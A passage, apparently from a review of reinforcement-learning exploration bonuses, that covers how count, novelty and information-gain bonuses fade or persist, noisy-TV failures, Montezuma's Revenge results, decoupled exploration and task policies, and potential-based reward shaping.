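The proof uses two arms. One gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.75 and 0 otherwise. The other gives a fixed reward, known to the agent, of slightly less than 0.75. For β = 2.5 and p = 1, the formula sets this fixed reward at about 0.731. After 133 pulls of the better arm, the typical error in its average is about 0.0375, but the bonus has fallen to 0.019. With a probability of roughly 16%, the average is so low that the better arm looks worse than the fixed one even with the bonus. The agent then switches to the fixed arm and never returns, because pulling it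 provides no new information. A bonus of 2.5/√n would still be 0.22 at that point, nearly six times the typical error.

The square root is therefore the fastest rate of decay that still allows for chance error, but a faster one may work better in practice. Kolter and Ng compared the two on a chain of five states in which the agent's action was reversed 20% of the time. They tried many values of β for each algorithm and kept the best, which was 2.5 for both. BEB, which has the faster decay, earned more reward over 5,000 steps, averaged over 500 trials, and settling on a bad policy was not a serious problem. It did worse with β set to 72, the value their theorem requires. They describe the domain as extremely small and the comparison as only an illustration.

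### A one-off cost or a permanent one

A simpler example shows what fading does for the agent. Two actions pay fixed rewards of 1.0 and 0.9, and each also earns a bonus of 0.5/√n, where n is the number of times the agent has tried it. Once the agent knows the better action well, that action's bonus is close to zero. The agent still tries the worse action as long as

$$0.9 + \frac{0.5}{\sqrt n} > 1.0,$$

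which holds until n reaches 25. It then drops the worse action. Each of those tries gave up 0.1 of task reward, so exploration has cost about 2.5 in total, whether training lasts a thousand steps or a billion. The policy after that point is the best one, and asymptotic performance is unaffected.

The agent would lose more reward if the actions were closer in value. For a gap of Δ, it tries the worse action about 0.25/Δ² times and loses about 0.25/Δ in total, so a gap of 0.01 means 2,500 tries and a loss of 25. With a bonus of 0.5/(1+n), the agent would drop the worse action after 4 tries when the gap is 0.1 and after 49 when it is 0.01, losing less than 0.5 in total in both cases. This is the appeal of BEB, and dropping the worse action early carries no risk here because the payoffs are fixed.

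Now suppose something about the worse action is random, and this noise keeps its bonus at 0.15 forever. The worse action appears to yield 1.05 and the better one 1.0, so the agent always chooses the worse one and loses 0.1 per step. After 25 steps it has lost as much as the other agent ever will, and after a million steps it has lost 100,000. More training doesn't help, because the agent already makes the best choice for the reward it receives, which includes the bonus.

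A permanent bonus makes the agent choose the worse action only when it favours that action by more than the gap in task reward. A leftover bonus of 0.05 on the worse action would change nothing, and neither would 0.15 on both actions.

Whether a bonus fades can depend on how it is implemented. Pseudo-counts are meant to grow as the agent revisits a state. But suppose the density model always moves its estimate 1% of the way towards the latest observation. For a state that makes up a tenth of the agent's experience, the estimate stays around 0.100 and another visit raises it to 0.109, so the pseudo-count is about 10 whether the agent has visited a thousand times or a million. The bonus therefore levels off at roughly 0.3. Bellemare and colleagues show that pseudo-counts keep pace with real counts only if the model's updates shrink in proportion to 1/n. *Count-Based Exploration with Neural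 Density Models* (2017), which replaces their simple model with a neural network, also notes that the theory requires a decaying learning rate.

Bonuses based on information gain fade more dependably. Caron and colleagues prove that they converge to zero once the agent is sufficiently certain about the environment's dynamics and rewards, but they may fade too soon. The information gained from a visit is at most one over the pseudo-count, so Bellemare and colleagues conclude that, by Kolter and Ng's theorem, a bonus proportional to immediate information gain explores too little for a PAC-MDP guarantee. They cite earlier work in which an agent that maximised the sum of its future information gains behaved optimally, but that agent has to plan its exploration in advance instead of reacting to each observation.

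### *Montezuma's Revenge*

The best-known evidence that bonuses help agents find reward comes from *Montezuma's Revenge*. The first level has 24 rooms full of traps, and most agents published before 2016 scored close to zero. Bellemare and colleagues added a bonus of $0.05/\sqrt{\hat N + 0.01}$ to a version of DQN. Within 50 million frames, their agent was consistently passing through 15 rooms. By 100 million frames, half as much training as the original DQN received, one run was consistently scoring 6,600.

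Two years later, Burda and colleagues combined RND with PPO, a widely used method for training policies. They compared this combination with PPO alone and with PPO plus a dynamics bonus, which rewards the agent for errors in predicting the next observation.

| Agent | Training frames | Score |
|---|---|---|
| DQN with pseudo-counts | 100 million | 6,600 (best run) |
| PPO, no bonus | about 2 billion | 2,497 (mean) |
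| PPO with dynamics bonus | about 2 billion | 400 (mean) |
| PPO with RND | about 2 billion | 8,152 (mean) |
| PPO with RND, more parallel games | about 16 billion | 10,070 (mean) |
| Average human | – | 4,753 |

The first row makes pseudo-counts look better than they should in comparison, because it gives a best run, while the other rows give means. Burda and colleagues report 3,700 for the same method in their comparison. Their best agents often found 22 of the 24 rooms, and a few runs completed the level.

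The agent without a bonus could still score. Burda and colleagues point out that even random play picks up the first key once every few hundred thousand steps, and that several methods without special exploration reliably reach about 2,500. The bonus helped with later rewards, which depend on longer chains of correct moves. Some agents trained on the RND bonus alone, with no game score, and still found more than half of the rooms. One run found 21. These agents scored points along the way because they had to pick up keys and open doors to see anything new. But the bonus did not encourage them to repeat a scoring action after it became familiar, and their scores were not consistently high. The task reward was still necessary for agents to keep using the scoring actions they had discovered.

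A bonus can fade too soon in practice as well as in theory. MBIE-EB recalculates its whole plan whenever the bonus changes, but a neural network learns gradually, so a bonus can disappear before the network has learned to follow it. Bellemare and colleagues note that DQN learns much more slowly than their density model. When Burda and colleagues ran more games in parallel, they trained the RND predictor on only a fraction of the new data to keep the bonus from fading faster.

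Later agents have beaten these scores, but RND remains in use. *Fine-tuning Reinforcement Learning Models is Secretly a Forgetting Mitigation Problem* (2024) still trains PPO with RND on the game, mostly with the 2018 settings. The 2018 results are good evidence that bonuses find reward sooner, at least in games where reward is this rare; on easier Atari games, bonuses can lower the score. The results are much weaker evidence that bonuses then fade. Burda and colleagues kept the bonus on throughout training and did not test whether the agents would have done better without it at the end, and later measurements found that some RND bonuses did not fade.

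### Noise that never becomes familiar

The clearest problem in the table is the 400 points that PPO scored with a dynamics bonus, far below its score with no bonus. Burda and colleagues found the trained agent going back and forth between two rooms. Their version of the game sometimes repeats the previous action at random, so an agent at the edge of a room can't know whether its next step will take it through. Its predictions there kept failing however much it practised, so it kept earning the bonus and stayed.

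This is the noisy-TV problem in a real game. Hou, An and Du (2025), in *Beyond Noisy-TVs*, define it by writing the next observation as $o' = g + \epsilon$, where g is the part that follows from the state and action and ϵ is noise with mean zero that has nothing to do with either. If the agent predicts ĝ, its expected squared error is

$$\mathbb E\lVert o' - \hat g\rVert^2 = \lVert g - \hat g\rVert^2 + \mathbb E\lVert\epsilon\rVert^2.$$

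Learning reduces the first term to zero but does not change the second. An agent rewarded for its errors therefore keeps receiving the second term wherever there is noise, like the permanent 0.15 in the two-action example. *BAMDP Shaping* (2024) classifies this as reward hacking, because the agent learns nothing useful from watching the screen while its error stays high.

The harm the noise does depends on the environment and the length of training. *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* (2018) put a television in a simulated maze and gave the agent an action that changed the channel. The noise mainly affected learning speed, which fell drastically, but with enough training some agents still learned to collect the maze's reward consistently. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, by contrast, the agent was still oscillating at the end of about 2 billion frames.

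Researchers have tried several ways of telling noise from novelty. ICM ignores changes that don't depend on the agent's actions, such as leaves moving in the wind. *How to Stay Curious while Avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation* (2021) recounts that this fails when the agent holds a television's remote control, because the picture then depends on what the agent does. RND's fixed target avoids this problem, but a screen that never repeats can still defeat a measure of novelty. *BAMDP Shaping* describes a bonus that would stop drawing the agent to a television that switches between a few preset pictures, but could keep it watching forever if the pictures were always new.

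Schmidhuber proposed a more direct remedy in 1991, rewarding improvement in prediction instead of error, and Hou and colleagues return to it. They train a second network to estimate the error that the previous version of the predictor would have made. The bonus is the logarithm of that error minus the logarithm of the current one, so if the error has halved, the bonus is log 2, about 0.69. When the agent watches static, the old and new errors are equal on average and the expected bonus is zero. They prove that, under a simple model of the noise, the bonus is zero exactly when the agent has gained no information. In their tests, agents with this bonus explored more of a noisy maze and scored higher on noisy Atari games than agents using existing methods. They still call robust exploration around noise an open problem, partly because many methods that eventually escape the noise waste a great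 deal of experience first.

### Dancing with skulls

A bonus can also outlast its usefulness when there is no obvious noise. Burda and colleagues noticed that their RND agents, after collecting all the rewards they could reliably get, often began to seek out dangerous situations. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, the agent jumped back and forth over a rolling skull, moved in between laser gates, and stepped on and off disappearing bridges. Burda and colleagues called this "dancing with skulls" and suggested that such moments remain comparatively novel because they are hard to reach and therefore rare in the agent's experience.

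This behaviour need not lower the score by much, since the agent had already collected the rewards it had learned to collect, but it shows that the bonus was still influencing the agent late in training. In a real robot, a lasting preference for near-accidents would matter a good deal even if the task score looked fine. Burda and colleagues observed the habit in their agents but did not measure how much it hurt performance.

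The same agents also missed rewards that required giving up earlier ones. The first level has four keys and six doors, and opening a door uses up a key. To finish the level, the agent must save two keys for the last two doors, passing up doors that are easier to find and give reward immediately. The novelty behind the final doors was too distant to outweigh those rewards, and the agents saved their keys only by accident. Burda and colleagues conclude that RND handles local exploration, such as whether to touch an object, but not plans that span a whole level.

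### An alarm and an uninformative display

All of these failures might come from imperfect learning. In *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?*, Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett (2026) remove that possibility by deriving what an agent would do if it maximised its bonus perfectly. They give the agent no task reward and examine only the evidence it gathers.

The main example is a machine with an alarm that either rings once, after an unknown delay, or never rings. The agent's first action sets the machine's mode permanently. If it inspects, it learns at once whether the alarm will ever ring, and the display then stays blank. If it plays, it doesn't find this out, but the display stays on and shows digits and randomly chosen colours when the agent presses its buttons. The agent knows the rule behind the display from the start, so it has nothing to learn from the display. In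 both modes the agent hears the alarm if it rings.

Viteri and colleagues say that one policy explores at least as well as another if someone with enough of the first agent's records, and nothing else, could produce records statistically indistinguishable from the second agent's. This must hold whichever possible world is the real one. The inspecting agent passes this test because it can copy its alarm observations and fill in the display by tossing coins according to the known rule. The playing agent fails because a thousand silent steps are compatible both with an alarm that rings on the next step and with one that never rings. It can only guess at the answer, and in the worst case it is wrong half the time.

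Several common bonuses nevertheless favour playing:

- With a count-based bonus, an inspecting agent collects roughly 200 over 10,000 steps, because it sees "blank" and "silent" almost all the time and the machine reports both with the same symbol. An agent that keeps pressing one display button spreads its observations over more symbols and collects about 340. Viteri and colleagues prove that for any horizon of 64 steps or more, every policy that maximises this bonus skips the inspection.
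- A bonus for surprising observations pays one bit on average each time the display shows a random colour, and it does so for ever. Here too every optimal policy skips the inspection, whatever the discount factor.
- Empowerment, a bonus for having influence over future observations, pays the agent for keeping a display that responds to its buttons.

Rewarding information gain leads to the right choice in this case. Inspection resolves one bit of uncertainty immediately, so the agent inspects if the discount factor is below 1. Without discounting, it has no preference for inspecting, because every policy eventually gains the same two bits. An agent that only waits will hear any alarm that rings, and as the silence continues it becomes nearly sure that none is coming.

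Other ways of scoring a change in beliefs can go wrong even though they ignore the display. Viteri and colleagues let an agent choose between learning four random bits at once and learning three of them one at a time, without ever seeing the fourth. A bonus that measures information gives 4 bits for the first option and 3 for the second. Another bonus adds up the absolute changes in the probabilities of the 16 possibilities. It gives 1.875 for learning all four bits at once, but 1 for each bit learned separately, for a total of 3. An agent with this second bonus prefers the option that teaches it less, because the bonus adds up the changes at each step instead of measuring the overall change.

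Viteri and colleagues also prove that such a bonus produces the best exploration under certain conditions. There must be finitely many possible worlds, and the agent must start by giving each of them some probability. The bonus must be the undiscounted total gain in a continuous, strictly convex function of the agent's beliefs, a family that includes information gain. Every improvement in exploration then raises the total. If some policy gathers all the evidence that any other could, the policies that maximise the bonus are exactly those that do so. No such policy exists in some cases, for example when the agent may read only one of two hidden bits. The alarm example breaks the requirement of finitely many worlds, since the delay can be any whole number.

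The results concern perfect maximisers in very small, artificial environments. A real learner may pick up useful evidence during training that its final policy would no longer seek, and because the alarm example has no task reward, it can't show that any score would fall. But the example does expose a gap in the argument from optimism. Strehl and Littman's guarantee compares the agent with the best policy from its current state. If the agent's first action leads irreversibly to a poorer part of the environment, it can behave optimally there and no further mistakes count against it. They chose this standard because no learner could avoid such a choice without prior knowledge. An agent that meets an irreversible choice while it is still exploring can therefore satisfy the guarantee and end with much less reward than it could have had.

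## The view that a mixed reward teaches a different task

An agent trained on a mixed reward is solving a different problem from the one its designer will evaluate it on, at least until the intrinsic bonus has faded. Critics of mixed rewards argue that the bonus often lasts throughout training, and that designers can keep the exploration and avoid this mismatch by training a separate policy on task reward alone.

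### When the best policies differ

Let $J_E(\pi)$ be the expected discounted task return of a policy π, as before, and $J_I(\pi)$ its expected discounted bonus. Let $\pi_E$ be the best policy for the task and $\pi_\lambda$ the best policy for the mixed reward. No policy beats $\pi_\lambda$ on the mixed reward, so

$$J_E(\pi_\lambda) + \lambda J_I(\pi_\lambda) \ge J_E(\pi_E) + \lambda J_I(\pi_E),$$

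and rearranging gives

$$0 \le J_E(\pi_E) - J_E(\pi_\lambda) \le \lambda\,\big[J_I(\pi_\lambda) - J_I(\pi_E)\big].$$

The middle term is the task return that the agent loses by optimising the mixed reward. It is zero if the best task policy collects as much bonus as any other policy. Otherwise, a policy with a lower task return can have the highest mixed return, but the loss is at most λ times the extra bonus that policy collects.

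A simple example shows that the loss can be real. Suppose an agent with γ = 0.99 is ten steps from a goal that gives a task reward of 1 on every step after the agent arrives. Walking there and staying has a return of 0.99¹⁰ × 100, or 90.4. The agent is also next to a corridor that gives no task reward but a lasting bonus b on each step. Staying in the corridor has a mixed return of 100λb, which is higher than 90.4 once λb exceeds 0.904. At λb = 0.90, the best policy under the mixed reward still gets the full task return of 90.4, but at 0.91 it stays in the corridor and gets none.

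The threshold falls as the goal gets harder to reach. If the goal is 100 steps away, the corridor wins once λb exceeds 0.37. If the goal is ten steps away but pays a single 1 and then ends the attempt, a λb of about 0.009 is enough. Distant, one-off rewards are the usual reason for adding a bonus in the first place, so the tasks that most need one are also easily distorted by it. (Potential-based shaping is an exception, because its payments cancel over time.)

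For a fixed bonus, raising the bonus weight λ never raises the task return of the best mixed-reward policy. The best policy at a higher weight collects at least as much bonus as the best policy at a lower weight. If it also earned more task reward, it would have been the better policy at the lower weight too. In experiments, a moderate λ may still give the highest score, because an agent that learns without a bonus may never find the task reward.

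A fading bonus eventually removes the distortion, but training may end first. Suppose the corridor has 1,000 squares, each giving a bonus of $10/\sqrt{n}$ on the nth visit, and the agent plans as though bonuses will keep their current size. It leaves only when the bonus drops below 0.904, after about 122 visits to every square, or 122,000 steps. If training stops at 100,000 steps, the final policy still has the agent walking up and down the corridor.

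*Measuring Empowerment from Offline Data for Intrinsically Motivated Exploration* (2026) describes a similar risk with empowerment, a bonus for influence over future observations. Adding it directly to the reward can keep an agent from leaving states where it has a lot of influence. The paper proposes instead scoring each step by the highest empowerment reached anywhere on the same trajectory, so leaving such a state no longer lowers the score.

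### Lasting bias and a moving target

In *Decoupled Exploration and Exploitation Policies for Sample-Efficient Reinforcement Learning*, Whitney, Bloesch and colleagues (2021) identify two faults in training on a mixed reward. The bias just described lasts as long as the bonus is above zero, and agents adapt too slowly to a bonus that keeps changing.

Most reinforcement-learning algorithms assume that the same action in the same state always has the same expected reward. A novelty bonus breaks this assumption because it is non-stationary, shrinking with every visit. An agent that updates its policy only between episodes may head for the most novel state it knows and stay there until the episode ends, even though the state stops being novel within a few steps. Many agents also learn from a replay buffer, which stores past steps with the bonus each one earned at the time. With a count bonus,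 the first visit to a room stays in the buffer with a bonus of 1 even when another visit would earn 0.1.

To isolate the bias, Whitney and colleagues used a 40-by-40 grid with the start and goal in opposite corners. They gave each agent 20 episodes of data from a skilled policy, so no agent had to discover the goal and a bonus could only get in the way. An agent without a bonus (Double DQN, a refinement of DQN) quickly learned the best route. With a count bonus added to its reward, the agent kept exploring instead of settling on that route.

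Without the warm start, the agent with no bonus explored little and would never have found the goal. The mixed-reward agent would have found it eventually, but after 100 episodes it too had visited only a small fraction of the grid. In another test with no task reward, it covered the grid much faster than random actions did, and faster still when Whitney and colleagues made it adapt more quickly to the changing bonus.

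### Two policies trained on the same experience

DEEP, the method that Whitney and colleagues propose, trains two policies from one replay buffer. The task policy learns from task reward alone and the exploration policy from the bonus alone. During training the agent multiplies the probabilities that the two policies give to each action, then rescales the products so that they add up to 1. Its chance of taking action a in state s is therefore

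$$\frac{\pi_{\text{explore}}(a\mid s)\,\pi_{\text{task}}(a\mid s)}{\sum_{a'} \pi_{\text{explore}}(a'\mid s)\,\pi_{\text{task}}(a'\mid s)}.$$

Suppose that at one door the task policy chooses red with probability 0.9 and blue with 0.1, while the exploration policy chooses red with 0.2 and blue with 0.8. The products are 0.18 and 0.08, which rescale to 69% for red and 31% for blue. The agent therefore tries blue about three times as often as it would under the task policy alone, but still usually takes the route that looks best. When training ends, the designer keeps only the task policy.

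Since the exploration policy never has to perform the task, DEEP can update it aggressively. The algorithm recalculates the bonus each time it relearns from a stored step, uses a high learning rate, and treats an untried action as though it led to a whole episode of novelty. On the warm-started grid, DEEP learned the task as fast as the agent without a bonus and explored far more than the mixed-reward agent during training.

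Whitney and colleagues then tested four simulated control tasks: catching a ball in a cup, reaching with an arm, turning a spinner with a finger, and walking. The original versions need little exploration, since many start the agent in useful positions or reward partial progress. They also tested a version of each task without this help. They compared Soft Actor-Critic (SAC) alone, SAC with a bonus added to its reward, and SAC with DEEP, with eight runs for each.

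The mixed reward made SAC much worse on two of the four original tasks and no better on the other two. On the harder versions, it helped on two tasks and hurt on two. DEEP did as well as SAC or slightly better on the original tasks, and learned much faster on the harder versions. The comparison was reasonably fair to the mixed reward, since the experimenters tried four bonus weights from 0.01 to 10 and used the one that worked best overall.

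These results support the complaint about mixed rewards better than they support any one part of DEEP, because DEEP differs from the mixed-reward agent in the number of policies, the way it chooses actions and the speed at which it adapts to the bonus. Whitney and colleagues did rule out the possibility that separate value estimates alone explain the results. They gave SAC separate estimates for task reward and bonus but had a single policy maximise the sum, and this agent never outperformed the ordinary mixed-reward one.

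Schäfer, Christianos and colleagues (2022) independently developed a similar method in *Decoupled Reinforcement Learning to Stabilise Intrinsically-Motivated Exploration*. In Decoupled RL, the exploration policy trains on the mixed reward and takes all the actions during training. A second policy learns from the resulting data using the task reward alone.

They designed one of their test tasks, Hallway, so that exploration would conflict with the task. The agent starts at the left end and earns a reward of 1 when it first reaches a goal some squares to the right, and another 1 for every ten steps it stays there. Some versions have more empty squares beyond the goal, and an exploration bonus rewards the agent for visiting them. The other task, DeepSea, is a grid with its only positive reward in the far bottom corner, so exploring helps the agent do the task. The table gives average task returns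 on the harder versions for agents trained with A2C, a standard policy-learning algorithm. "Hallway 30-30" has 30 squares before the goal and 30 after it.

| Task | No bonus | Count bonus, mixed | Count bonus, decoupled | ICM, mixed | ICM, decoupled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSea 14 | 0.00 | 0.94 | 0.65 | 0.69 | 0.52 |
| DeepSea 20 | 0.00 | 0.74 | 0.42 | 0.54 | 0.27 |
| DeepSea 24 | 0.00 | 0.11 | 0.07 | 0.46 | 0.08 |
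| DeepSea 30 | 0.00 | −0.01 | 0.09 | 0.08 | 0.05 |
| Hallway 20-0 | 0.42 | 0.61 | 0.42 | 0.27 | 0.44 |
| Hallway 20-20 | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.70 | 0.78 | 0.53 |
| Hallway 30-0 | 0.28 | −0.33 | 0.55 | 1.16 | 0.52 |
| Hallway 30-30 | 0.42 | −0.06 | 0.22 | 0.64 | 0.97 |

The decoupled agent did better in only 6 of these 16 comparisons. Decoupling helped most with the count bonus in the two longest Hallways, where the mixed-reward agent did worse than an agent with no bonus. It recovered all of that loss in one Hallway and about half in the other. In DeepSea, where the bonus is aligned with the task, a second policy had little bias to remove and usually did worse.

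Each figure averages 100 evaluations spread over training, so it combines speed with final performance. Schäfer and colleagues report that some decoupled agents learned faster in three of the harder tasks, reaching high returns with up to 40% fewer episodes than the best mixed-reward agents. They used only five runs per method, and returns varied a lot.

Decoupling also made the agents less sensitive to λ. In the smallest DeepSea, two of the three decoupled agents got close to the best possible return at almost every λ from 0.01 to 100. In Hallway the improvement was slight, and no agent learned much when λ was very large or very small. This makes sense because λ still determines what the exploration policy does, and therefore what data the other policy gets.

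### Retraining after exploration

Sobol Mark, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Offline Pretraining for Online RL*, wait until exploration is over before training the task policy. Their framework, OOO (offline-to-online-to-offline), works as follows:

1. If there are data from earlier attempts at the task, a policy trains on them with task reward plus bonus.
2. That policy explores the environment, still training on the mixed reward, until it has used up its budget of steps.
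3. A new policy trains from scratch on all the data, with the task reward alone.

The last step uses offline reinforcement learning, which learns from a fixed dataset without further interaction. Offline methods are usually pessimistic, meaning they assign low values to actions that the data hardly cover.

A small maze shows why this might help. A wall stands between the agent and its goal, and the existing data contain only a long route over the top. Without a bonus, the agent keeps to that route. It needs a large count bonus, with a weight of 5 against a task reward of 1, to explore elsewhere. It then finds the way under the wall, but under the best policy for the mixed reward, it no longer tries to reach the goal. The agent never travels the shortest route from start to finish, but its data contain the pieces of that route, and a policy retrained offline combines them.

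Sobol Mark and colleagues acknowledge that the maze exaggerates the problem, so they also measured the average RND bonus during training in two larger tasks, one with a robot hand that moves a ball and the other with a four-legged robot in a large maze (AntMaze). The bonus did not fall to zero in either task, and in AntMaze it rose as training went on. RND bonuses may still fade in other tasks or with longer training, but a designer can't assume that they will be gone by the end of training.

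On six standard robot-hand and kitchen tasks, OOO raised the average score of an offline method that can continue learning online, IQL, from 66.7 to 84.3. It raised the average of a second method, Cal-QL, from 65.6 to 75, although Cal-QL's score fell on two kitchen tasks. In these comparisons the original agents had no bonus, so the gains come from both better exploration and retraining.

Sobol Mark and colleagues retrained a policy from scratch on task reward alone, using exactly the data that an IQL agent with an RND bonus had collected. The new policy could do better even where the original agent had done no better, or worse, than IQL without the bonus. Starting from scratch might explain the improvement, since networks can overfit to their early data. To test this, they retrained another policy from scratch on the same data but left the bonus in its reward, and it did much worse than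 the first. This is the best evidence among these experiments that including the bonus in the reward lowers final performance, because only the reward differed between the two retrained policies.

OOO also helped on two locomotion tasks with sparse rewards and no earlier data. RLPD, a strong learner, never reached the goal in either task. With an RND bonus it succeeded in 18% and 37% of attempts, and the retrained policies succeeded in 48% and 98%. Each of these four figures is an average of five runs, and the results varied widely between runs for all but the 98%, where they were close. Retraining also sampled rewarded steps more often than they occurred in the data, so removing the bonus may not account for the whole gain.

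### Learning from another policy's data

The main technical objection is that deep networks learn badly from data that another policy collected. Ostrovski, Castro and Dabney (2021), in *The Difficulty of Passive Learning in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, tested this by training two identical networks on Atari games with the same data in the same order. Only one of them, the active agent, chose actions during training. The other, the passive agent, usually performed far worse, although the data were evidently good enough to learn from.

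This happens because the active agent corrects its own mistakes. If it overvalues an action, it tries the action and sees the poor result. The passive agent can overvalue the same action indefinitely, because the data rarely include it. After 100 million steps, the two agents preferred different actions in more than 75% of states on average across 57 games. Training the passive network towards the active network's value estimates closed only a small part of the gap. Ostrovski and colleagues also started some passive agents as exact copies of a trained agent, then trained them on that agent's data. The copies' scores dropped rapidly in all but the easiest games.

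This is a serious problem for Decoupled RL, whose task policy never acts during training. But the passive agent did better relative to the active one when the active agent took more random actions and so covered more alternatives. Data from an exploration policy could therefore be easier to learn from than data from a policy that always takes its highest-valued actions. This depends on whether the data include the actions that the passive policy is likely to overvalue.

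The policies can also drift too far apart. Decoupled A2C multiplies each update by an importance weight, $\pi_{\text{task}}(a\mid s)/\pi_{\text{explore}}(a\mid s)$, because a different policy chose the action. If the task policy takes an action 90% of the time and the exploration policy takes it 1% of the time, the weight is 90, and a single step can overwhelm the rest of the data. Schäfer and colleagues found that some of the drops in return coincided with unstable weights, and capping the weights did not fix the problem. Adding a penalty for divergence between the policies kept them closer together and made returns steadier, but it also tied the task policy to the exploration policy again.

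DEEP limits the drift by using both the task policy and the exploration policy to choose every action. Griesbach and D'Eramo (2025), in *Learning to Explore in Diverse Reward Settings via Temporal-Difference-Error Maximization*, point out that multiplying the two policies works only if they overlap. If the task policy gives an action a probability of 0.001, the agent will seldom take it, even if the exploration policy gives it a high probability.

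OOO relies on pessimism instead. When Sobol Mark and colleagues replaced IQL with TD3, a standard method without pessimism, and trained it on the same data, the value estimates exploded and the retrained policy was useless on both tasks they tried. The pessimistic version still takes a lot of computation because it retrains from scratch, and its result can be sensitive to the settings of the offline method. Decoupling doesn't guarantee a good result either. Chen and colleagues found a decoupled version of RND to be a weak baseline when they tested EIPO, their method of adjusting the bonus during training.

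### Data that the exploration policy misses

Even a perfect offline learner can learn only from the experience that was collected. An exploration policy collects varied experience, but learning the task may require many examples of one difficult manoeuvre. In the longer Hallways, most agents learned to reach the goal but then stepped back and forth instead of staying on it. Schäfer and colleagues suggest that agents rarely discovered the benefit of staying because each step of waiting carries a small penalty and the next reward comes only after ten steps.

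They also tried training the exploration policy on the bonus alone. In the smallest DeepSea, the task policy still learned to solve the task, although the exploration policy never scored well. In a Hallway with 20 squares on each side of the goal, the task policy learned less well than when the exploration policy also received task reward. Including some task reward apparently helps the exploration policy gather relevant data, though these tests used only three runs.

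Exploring broadly can also take longer to find a goal than moving at random. Whitney and colleagues built a corridor with a tiny goal close to the start, and SAC found it sooner through random movements than DEEP did. When they instead put a goal with a reward of 0.1 near the start and one with a reward of 1 at the far end, SAC stopped at the nearer goal while DEEP went on to the better one.

In the bachelor's thesis *Investigating Mode-Switching and Reward Stream Separation in Hard-Exploration Problems*, Van den Bempt found similarly mixed results in a grid of 48 squares with several poor rewards and a distant treasure. The agents alternated between exploring and collecting reward. When they switched on a fixed schedule, agents with separate value tables for task reward and bonus found the best route in every run, while those with a combined table often failed. Under another rule, which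 kept the agents exploring nearly all the time, those with separate tables failed in 3 of 20 runs and earned much lower returns during training, since an exploring agent had no reason to return to the treasure once it was no longer new.

### Decoupling in 2025 and 2026

Decoupling has not become a standard method. Researchers are still experimenting with which policy should act, what it should optimize and how much information about the task it should receive.

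Griesbach and D'Eramo reward their exploration policy for finding errors in the task policy's value estimates. At each step, each policy proposes an action and estimates its advantage, and the agent is more likely to take the action with the larger estimate. The explorer seeks the largest single error it can reach rather than the largest total because reaching a goal often ends the episode, so a total would reward it for avoiding the goal, as in the corridor problem.

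Griesbach and D'Eramo added the method, called SEE, to SAC without changing SAC's settings. They tested it on eight tasks, each in a dense-reward version, a sparse-reward version and a version that penalised every action. SEE made little difference with dense rewards, helped somewhat with sparse ones and helped most when actions were penalised. In tests that removed one component at a time, mixing the two policies' actions mattered most. The method roughly doubles the computation. Griesbach and D'Eramo did not compare it with a mixed reward, so their results don't show which is better.

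*Intrinsic Reward Policy Optimization for Sparse-Reward Environments* (Cho and Tran, 2026) keeps the two policies connected. Its algorithm, IRPO, makes several copies of a base policy and updates each copy five times on a different intrinsic reward. It then measures the task reward the copies earn and adjusts the base policy so that future copies will earn more. The final policy is one of these copies, so intrinsic reward still shapes its last few updates, but the base policy learns to compensate for them.

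In nine tasks, mostly mazes, IRPO had the highest final return or tied for it. A recent version of RND that adds its bonus to the task reward did little better than no bonus in four of the tasks and learned nothing in a robot-reaching task. IRPO also used a different kind of intrinsic reward, so the decoupling may not explain the whole difference. When Cho and Tran trained the base policy directly on the explorers' data with importance weights, it performed poorly and its results varied widely between runs, which fits the objection about instability.

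*Decoupling Exploration and Policy Optimization* (Mhammedi and Cohan, 2026) goes furthest and explores without training a policy. The method runs many copies of a simulated game from saved points, mostly repeating randomly chosen actions for short stretches. It regularly picks the surviving copy with the highest game score, using the RND error to break ties, and restarts failed copies from that copy's state. Novelty can never outweigh task reward in this ranking, so there is no λ to choose. A policy then learns from the best trajectories with the game's own reward, starting near the end of each one and working backwards.

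| Game | RND | MEME | Go-Explore | Search phase | Trained policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Montezuma's Revenge* | 8,152 | 9,429 | 43,791 | 98,249 | 196,312 |
| *Pitfall!* | −3 | 7,821 | 6,945 | 54,440 | 101,972 |
| *Venture* | 1,859 | 2,583 | 2,281 | 5,012 | 6,436 |

MEME is a later agent that trains on intrinsic rewards, and Go-Explore is an earlier method that also returns to saved states. The same approach solved three robot-hand tasks and AntMaze from images, with success rates of 95% to 100%. The search for the hand tasks included a small extra reward for touching the right object, but the final training did not.

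The gap in scores is far too large to dismiss, although the budgets were unequal. Each *Montezuma's Revenge* policy learned from ten searches of 400 million frames, or 4 billion frames, compared with about 2 billion for RND. Training the policy also took far more resources than the search. When Mhammedi and Cohan removed the novelty measure, the search failed on that game, so the agent still needed something to direct it towards unfamiliar states. The method also needs a simulator that can return to saved states, so most physical robots cannot explore this way.

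## The view that a bonus can leave the best policy unchanged

A designer can choose an extra reward that changes every policy's return by the same amount, instead of training a second policy. The agent can still follow this reward from step to step, but the policy with the highest mixed return also has the highest task return.

### Payments that cancel

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, describe a form of extra reward with this property. The designer gives each state s a score Φ(s), called its potential. A step from s to s′ then earns

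$$F(s,s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s).$$

Over N steps, the potential of every state along the way enters the discounted sum twice, with a plus sign when the agent arrives and a minus sign when it leaves:

$$\begin{aligned}\sum_{t=0}^{N-1}\gamma^t\big[\gamma\Phi(s_{t+1})-\Phi(s_t)\big] &= \big[\gamma\Phi(s_1)-\Phi(s_0)\big]+\big[\gamma^2\Phi(s_2)-\gamma\Phi(s_1)\big]+\dots+\big[\gamma^N\Phi(s_N)-\gamma^{N-1}\Phi(s_{N-1})\big]\\ &= \gamma^N\Phi(s_N)-\Phi(s_0).\end{aligned}$$

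If the task never ends and Φ is bounded, the term $\gamma^N\Phi(s_N)$ shrinks to zero. Only −Φ(s₀) remains, and no policy can affect it because the agent hasn't acted yet. Likewise, from any later state s, the bonus lowers the value of every action by Φ(s), so their order stays the same.

If the task does end, $\gamma^N\Phi(s_N)$ depends on where and when the agent finishes, so the agent could earn more reward by finishing in a poor state with a high potential than in a good state with a low one. The designer therefore has to set the potential to zero wherever an attempt ends. Müller and Kudenko (2025), in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, point out that this also applies to attempts that the experimenter cuts off after a fixed number of steps.

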